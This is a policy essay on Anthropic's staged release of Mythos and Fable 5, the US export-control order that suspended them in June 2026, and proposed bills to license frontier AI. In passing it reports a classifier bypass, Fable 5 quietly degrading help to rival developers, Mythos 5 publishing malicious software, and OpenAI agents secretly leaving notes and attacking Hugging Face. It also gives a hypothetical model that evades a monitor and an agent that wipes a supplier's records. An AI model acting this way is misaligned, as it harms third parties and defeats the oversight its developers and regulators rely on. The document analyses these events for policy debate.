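Early in 2026 Anthropic used a new model, Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in widely used software. The model found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A company that finds such a flaw can repair it, but a criminal can use it to break in. On 7 April Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available.

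Some people suspected that the staged release was a publicity stunt. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the caution. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the institute's simulated attack on a company network, compared with 16 for the next best model.

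Eleven outside partners received the model at launch, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to find and fix software flaws before other developers had equally capable models, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards, test them on a less dangerous model and eventually release models as capable as Mythos to everyone. The plan resembled graduated authorisation, except that Anthropic itself decided what evidence was good enough.

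Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum got past the limits on access to Mythos on the day it was announced and were still using it two weeks later.

Later in April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's work with the model.

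Anthropic expanded access on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and its partners. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. This brought the total to about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

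By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That is good evidence that the model was useful, but finding flaws protects people only once someone repairs them. Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against hacking.

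The most important safeguards in Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so a programmer fixing a harmless fault might get an answer from the older model, though this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse.

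Before the launch, outside testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic reported that they found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

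A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It had been working on them for months and had doubled the staff on the problem, so the work may have been nearly finished. A regulator would still have wanted to know what had changed during that week.

Anthropic also expanded access from about 200 organisations to the whole world in a day, whereas California made Waymo seek approval for each new area and type of road. Anthropic could have offered Fable 5 to a few thousand ordinary customers first and watched how they tried to get round the classifiers.

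### The order of 12 June

Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and US officials feared that foreign hackers could exploit it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were particularly worried about China.

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post summarised by Fortune (2026) that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take the models down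 and refused to describe the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The company now needed permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Because it could not check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

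By this report's definitions, the order was a suspension of two products. It was odd because it restricted access by nationality rather than danger. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company described the security flaws in the demonstration it had seen as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any trick. It argued that withdrawing every model with a fault like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to define that power in law, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

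After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic added that even Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could reproduce the report's one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong incentive to understate the problem. But the government later allowed Fable 5 to return with a fix aimed at this one technique, which suggests that officials also came to see the fault as limited.

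### Customers and defenders

More than a hundred technology executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg that security teams had only a short time to strengthen their systems before attackers got similar tools, and that the order shortened that time.

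Some early Glasswing partners kept access to Mythos Preview because the order named only the two newer models. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* noted that they included banks and technology firms. Network equipment maker Cisco and security company Dragos publicly confirmed that they still had access. However, heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported that ENISA lost its access and that JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong.

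Staged release therefore kept some defenders supplied during the shutdown, since they already had an earlier version when the later ones became unavailable. But this was partly luck, because Lutnick could have included Mythos Preview in the letter too. The foreign defenders who had only just joined also gained little from the arrangement.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* put the number of organisations at more than 100, all American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

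The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted ordinary programming more often. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to let the government test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

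Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted a post in which Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the language of a licensing authority, although Congress had not created one. The terms resembled a permit's, but they came out of private talks with one company under pressure.

The talks also focused on people misusing the models. A month later Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had published malicious software during a test, which better classifiers on users' requests would not have prevented.

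Anthropic has since added some of the steps that were missing in June. In August it put Mythos 5 inside security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of these products receive outputs such as a suggested repair but cannot give the model instructions. In October Anthropic opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. Both families are in use again in newer versions. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, and Mythos 5.2 is restricted to vetted organisations.

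### Why officials acted

Anthropic had said publicly for two months that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general use, so officials had good reason to fear serious harm when Amazon reported a gap in the safeguards of a public version. This would explain why they reacted so strongly to a finding that, according to Anthropic, weaker models could reproduce. Nobody ordered the company to withdraw those weaker models. Scientists may have frightened people in a similar way in 1974 when they paused their own recombinant DNA experiments.

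Yet officials could learn about Mythos without Anthropic's announcements. The National Security Agency was using it, and a British government institute had measured its abilities. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials were evidently worried about hacking by frontier models in general. If Anthropic had released Mythos quietly in April, officials would probably have learned of the danger anyway, perhaps from an attack.

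Others see the order as part of a separate quarrel between the government and Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that on 30 April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. In June, with that label still in place, the government also deemed Anthropic's models too dangerous for foreigners.

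The timing doesn't fit simple revenge. The White House had been repairing relations since April because its agencies wanted Mythos, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days while the Pentagon's dispute continued. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before general release instead of issuing an order after it, but Fable 5 was already public when Amazon's warning reached them. The quarrel more convincingly explains why the talks collapsed in an afternoon. Officials who distrusted Amodei were unlikely to accept his word that the fault was minor, and he had little reason to assume that their unexplained threat was real.

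None of these readings involves an accident. The order followed a demonstration by researchers, and Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. The alarm came from officials, and the public played almost no part. The order shows that a government can shut down a product without waiting for harm or for voters to demand action.

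The shutdown never extended beyond two models, and nobody in the government proposed to ban frontier AI because of it. Staged release deserves only limited credit for that. The obvious remedy on 12 June was to move Fable 5 back a stage and leave Mythos 5 with its vetted users, much as California later sent Waymo's freeway cars back to testing with a driver. Lutnick had no law designed for this, so he used export controls, which stopped both models. Two weeks later he came close to that remedy by approving a list of trusted organisations. A company's release stages are much more useful to a government that has the legal power to choose between them.

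The order could also make developers less willing to cooperate voluntarily. Ten days earlier, the president had issued an executive order asking them to submit models for testing before release. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards, and it still lost the model three days after launch. A legal expert speaking to Bloomberg questioned why another developer would cooperate after that.

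### Scarce computers and favoured firms

Some critics thought Anthropic restricted its models because it was short of computing power, and cited safety because it sounded better in public. The White House had raised the shortage in April. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", but about six weeks later it warned that many subscribers would have to pay extra for Fable 5 after 22 June unless capacity allowed otherwise. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also attributed that limit on subscribers' access to capacity.

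A shortage of computers explains rationing much better than it explains vetting. A company with too few computers can raise its prices or cap each customer's use without checking who its customers are. Prices are also evidence against a shortage as the main reason for the restrictions. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $40 for the current version, which is still available only to vetted organisations. Prices are an imprecise measure of scarcity, but if scarcity were the main reason, Anthropic should have relaxed the restrictions more as prices fell. In April, scarcity and caution may both have played a part. If Anthropic could not have served the whole public anyway, it gave up less by being cautious than it seemed to.

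The complaint about favouritism is harder to answer. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with smaller security firms that had no access. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer added that this made Anthropic a more attractive target for thieves.

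Anthropic could reply that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, a village shop that uses the browser is safer too. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. But none of this helps the shop's own booking system, and the shopkeeper could not apply for access to Mythos in April.

Fable 5 was a clearer case of a conflict of interest. At launch, Anthropic set it to give less effective help to people developing rival frontier language models, without telling them. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, said it would have been much better to drop them. A company that controls access for safety can easily use the same controls against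 competitors, and outsiders may not notice.

The favouritism continued under government control. The first approved list excluded every foreign partner, and Chatham House described its members as big companies and agencies. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in Bloomberg that companies would start "competing for political favors" instead of customers. Anthropic has proposed that Congress put the rules into law and apply them equally to every frontier developer.

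## Proposals to license frontier AI in steps

The US had no law for licensing AI when the government stopped Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later that month. In July officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described this as "formalizing the practice of government approval" for public release. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give such approval a legal basis. Some would extend approval to a developer's internal use of a model, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

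### The main schemes

| Scheme | What it acts on | Who can block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | Release, through a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Nobody, under the order itself | In force since June 2026 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Safety plans and audits; emergency orders on training, internal use or release | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | In a House committee since July; sponsor has since revised it |
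| **MONITOR Act** | Release, which needs approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced 3 December |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Internal use and release; limits on the pace of development; emergency halts | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | Release, after compulsory testing by the Energy Department | A developer that avoids the tests may not release | Introduced 2025; not passed |
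| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | Release and use after release | European Commission, which can have a model restricted or withdrawn | In force; Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| **California, New York and Illinois laws** | Published safety plans and incident reports, with some reporting on internal use | Nobody | California's in force since January 2026; New York's starts in January 2027; Illinois has enacted one |

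Like the Kill Switch Act, these bills will lapse in January unless they pass first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The state laws are the furthest from licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules but cannot stop a model from being deployed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, whereas in 2023 OpenAI openly called for licensing.

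The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers need no approval before release, but the Commission can make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model afterwards. The act exempts models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI's unreleased prototype fits this description fairly well.

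### A voluntary review with consequences

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the order expressly does not create a compulsory licence. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed up to 90 days.

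The details are in a separate framework that the White House does not plan to publish. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people who attended or heard about briefings, reported that the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Various officials would conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did.

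Developers have good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days, and officials can use export controls again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's task force on superintelligence had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The review did not prevent the July breach, which began the day after news that officials had cleared GPT-5.6. On 9 July, agents that included a version of the same model with weaker safeguards began attacking Hugging Face. Officials may have judged the public version correctly, but the danger arose in an internal test, and officials were encouraging companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

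### What the bills would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It too was mostly ready beforehand, because its core came from a seven-week-old discussion draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* noted.

Under the July version, the largest developers would hire a private verifier, licensed by the government, to check whether their safety measures were good enough. Developers would not need permission for each model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident.

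The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office sets out how such a suspension would end. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires written findings and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Each order must state what the company has to do to get it lifted, and the government must justify the order if the company asks for a hearing. These provisions carefully address the danger that a suspension becomes a ban because nobody acts to end it, as nearly happened with research on tuberculosis.

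Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to an ordinary licence, because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers. The older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would assign testing to the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would apply to any developer whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power.

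A fifth proposal may matter more than any of these because John Thune, the Senate majority leader, is helping to write it. In September, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described talks on a bill that would require companies to design AI in ways that prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators had not published any text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

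### One model under the strictest draft

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main proposals. The bill to ban superintelligence would be harsher, but it pairs its permits with a ban. The following example shows how the SAFE draft might work. A hypothetical company, Alder, wants to build a model called Alder 4 after the law has fully taken effect. The specific conditions and test results in the example are invented.

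Before training, Alder writes a safety plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how fast it increases inputs such as computing power. It can also require a given level of human oversight. Suppose it allows Alder three times the computing power of its previous model and requires an engineer to approve every experiment an AI agent designs.

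Alder's programmers want to use the finished model to write code. This counts as internal deployment, so government evaluators working in Alder's offices test the model first. The model gets around a monitor in two of 500 trials. Alder fixes the fault, and the model meets the government's standards on the second attempt.

Four months later Alder wants to sell the model. The evaluators test it again, and the Commerce Secretary, who could block the sale, allows it. Then an agent running on Alder 4 wipes a hospital supplier's records while trying to free up disk space. Alder reports the incident. The supplier can seek damages because the draft makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the danger is serious and immediate, the Secretary can order Alder to stop the model.

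This is graduated authorisation, but with few steps. Alder expands access from its own staff to the whole public at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, unless the government's standards add an intermediate step.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a finer scale. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A shared scale helped Cambridge, Massachusetts, decide which DNA experiments to allow in 1977. AI safeguards would need much more frequent testing than a laboratory's, because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can search for weaknesses in their containment, as OpenAI's agents did.

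### Whether it would have stopped the July breach

The SAFE draft covers internal use, so it comes closer to addressing the breach than a rule about release would. But its first compulsory test might have come too late, because OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes during training and attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. A company would have to run the required tests before it had permission to use the model internally. A regulator could argue that running hundreds of agents with their safeguards off is already internal deployment, and a court might have to decide.

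The government evaluators in the building would probably have helped more. They might have let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did, but they would have had less interest in finishing the test and could have asked the Commerce Secretary for an emergency order. CAISI's power to require human oversight would have helped even more if CAISI had used it to make companies monitor their tests.

The SAFE draft's timing is a serious weakness. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Congress would have had to pass it by November 2024 for it to cover the first notes in May 2026. If it becomes law in early 2027, most of it will apply from the middle of 2028.

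Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer would have had to report the breach, because any loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the breach would not have qualified on that ground. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have been harder to justify, because the damage in July was small and the Secretary would have had to show that the next escape could foreseeably kill 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage.

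### Halving incidents might not halve bans

Suppose serious incidents happen *r* times a year, and each has a probability *q* of leading to a ban. The expected number of bans per year is then *r* × *q*. If licensing halves *r* and changes *q* to *q′*, the expected number becomes *r* × *q′* / 2, which is lower only if *q′* is less than twice *q*.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The last column gives the chance of at least one ban in five years, which is 1 − e^(−5*rq*) if incidents occur independently at a steady rate.

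| | Incidents a year (*r*) | Chance that each brings a ban (*q*) | Bans a year (*r* × *q*) | Chance of a ban within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No licensing** | 4 | 5% | 0.20 | 63% |
| **Half the incidents, same *q*** | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 39% |
| **Half the incidents, lower *q*** | 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 18% |
| **Half the incidents, double *q*** | 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 63% |
| **Half the incidents, triple *q*** | 2 | 15% | 0.30 | 78% |

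Licensing might lower *q* by giving regulators the option to suspend a license, or raise it because the state had approved the system. If government evaluators had worked in the company's offices and approved the model twice before an accident, people might reasonably conclude that nobody can make such models safe.

The value of *q* could also rise without anyone reacting more strongly, because licensing tests catch common, minor faults more easily than rare, severe ones. Suppose three of the four incidents each year are minor, each with a 1 per cent chance of bringing a ban, and the fourth is severe, with a 17 per cent chance. The expected rate is then 0.20 bans a year. If licensing prevents two of the minor incidents, the number of incidents halves, but the expected rate of bans falls only to 0.18 a year. A regulator who wants to prevent a ban should therefore care much more about the severe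 incident than about the total.

Nobody can estimate *q* well from the events of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's testing institute together disclosed about ten incidents in which models acted on outside systems without permission, and no country banned frontier AI as a result. Even if those incidents were independent and equally serious, *q* could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The illustration also leaves out bans that happen without an incident. Austria rejected nuclear power before any major accident, and the order against Fable 5 followed a demonstration by researchers.

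### Developers who want limits on the power to block

Leading developers support giving the government some power to stop unsafe models, partly because a law defining that power would protect them from its open-ended use. Anthropic asked for such a law after losing Fable 5, and in October Politico obtained a draft that the company had been showing to legislators. Under the draft, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

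In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right for Fable 5, because the draft would have required officials to show that its fault threatened a catastrophe. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up the political will for a stronger one.

Anthropic's best reply is that officials' present power is strong only because nobody has defined it. A company will hesitate to report a fault if it can lose its product in an afternoon for reasons officials won't explain. Legal limits could make developers more candid and help an order survive in court. But these benefits justify clear procedures more than a high threshold. California's regulators can impose small restrictions, such as keeping robotaxis off freeways, without showing that dozens of people might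 die. A similar range of smaller powers would suit AI better than a single power reserved for catastrophes.

### A licence for something nobody can control

People who want to ban superintelligence object that no licence can make it safe, because it might resist being shut down and no test could prove in advance that it would not. Under the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, for example, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a real chance of disaster.

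The best reply is that a licensing authority can refuse to grant licences. If nobody can show that a superintelligent system would stay under control, refusing every application amounts to a ban until someone can. Hashim and colleagues conclude that, under the SAFE draft, CAISI could use its powers over pace and human oversight to prohibit fully automated AI research, the route by which many expect superintelligence to appear. NIH's DNA rules likewise forbade some experiments at every level of containment.

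That reply depends on a regulator being willing to refuse a licence. American nuclear regulators found it hard to refuse a plant that a company had almost finished building, and frontier developers are spending far more. Regulators can also be pressured into granting a licence they would have refused on the evidence when a rival country seems close to success. Someone who thinks a single mistake would kill everyone will want the refusal written into law so that an official cannot reverse it.

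Both camps can support the same bill for now. In September a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories asked for binding government standards and independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment, and called these measures a "minimum threshold". Licensing might satisfy some signatories, but others may treat it as a step towards a ban.

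### Evaluators with five customers

Another objection is that the largest companies will end up controlling the body that licenses them. They have the experts and can pay for lobbying, and they may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act.

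The rules need not burden small firms. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier for continuous checks.

Keeping the verifiers independent is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's June proposals, counts roughly five frontier developers. A private verifier with only five possible customers has a strong reason not to offend any of them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator could still worry that a bad result would lose it next year's contract. The July FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, and would have Congress's auditors report on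 the market every year.

The institute suggests that because there are so few developers, the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently. The SAFE draft takes this approach. It removes the payment but requires skilled staff, whom AI companies can usually pay much more. The institute also warns that the release gate in OpenAI's plan "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about a new official who would have to write the rules, license the verifiers, read the incident reports and advise on emergency orders. An overworked office could approve models too readily or delay them for months, which for a developer would be much like a moratorium.

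Companies also want federal rules to replace state ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Even so, Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act would both have overridden some of those laws. A single set of federal rules would spare developers from complying with different laws in each state, but the public would have no state rules to fall back on if the federal regulator became too friendly with the industry. All three of the newest proposals keep stronger state laws in place, which makes such capture less dangerous.

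### Secret tests

Under the executive order, developers don't know in advance what the tests will contain or what counts as failing, and the public knows even less. Applicants for a driving licence don't know the route in advance either, but they do know what counts as a fail.

In a letter about the Fable 5 order, Representative Liccardo's office and colleagues from both parties asked what legal powers the Commerce Department had used and how it would decide to restore access. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, asked which agencies and officials judge the risks and make the decisions.

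Officials have a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since publishing detailed hacking tests could teach attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass without making it safer. But this doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long they may take, which decisions a company can appeal, or what happens to a model that fails. The group that reviewed dangerous pathogen research also kept much of its work secret, and it had very little evidence to offer when people later demanded proof that someone had been overseeing the laboratories.

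### Models that a licence cannot reach

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and no authority can recall every copy. The White House's framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. A licence could still cover the decision to publish the weights, which deserves the strictest test because it is the only step that nobody can reverse.

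Foreign developers also pose a problem, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The July FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer operating in American or foreign commerce, and the EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. A Chinese company selling in the United States or the EU would therefore have to comply, but Italy's dealings with DeepSeek suggest that a company with little to lose may ignore the regulator.

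Supporters of licensing can reply that most of the danger still comes first from the few American companies with the most capable models. Holding those models back for a few months gives defenders time to repair their software, which is what Project Glasswing aimed to do. This is a good reason to license the companies that the law can reach, but defenders get less time as other developers catch up.

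The gap also makes licensing less effective at preventing bans. In the invented example, suppose half of the four yearly incidents come from developers outside the scheme. Halving the incidents among licensed developers then reduces the total only from four to three. A rise of just a third in the chance that each incident leads to a ban, from 5 to about 6.7 per cent, would cancel the benefit. An accident with a foreign model could also turn people against the licensed ones, as Germany's response to Fukushima suggests.
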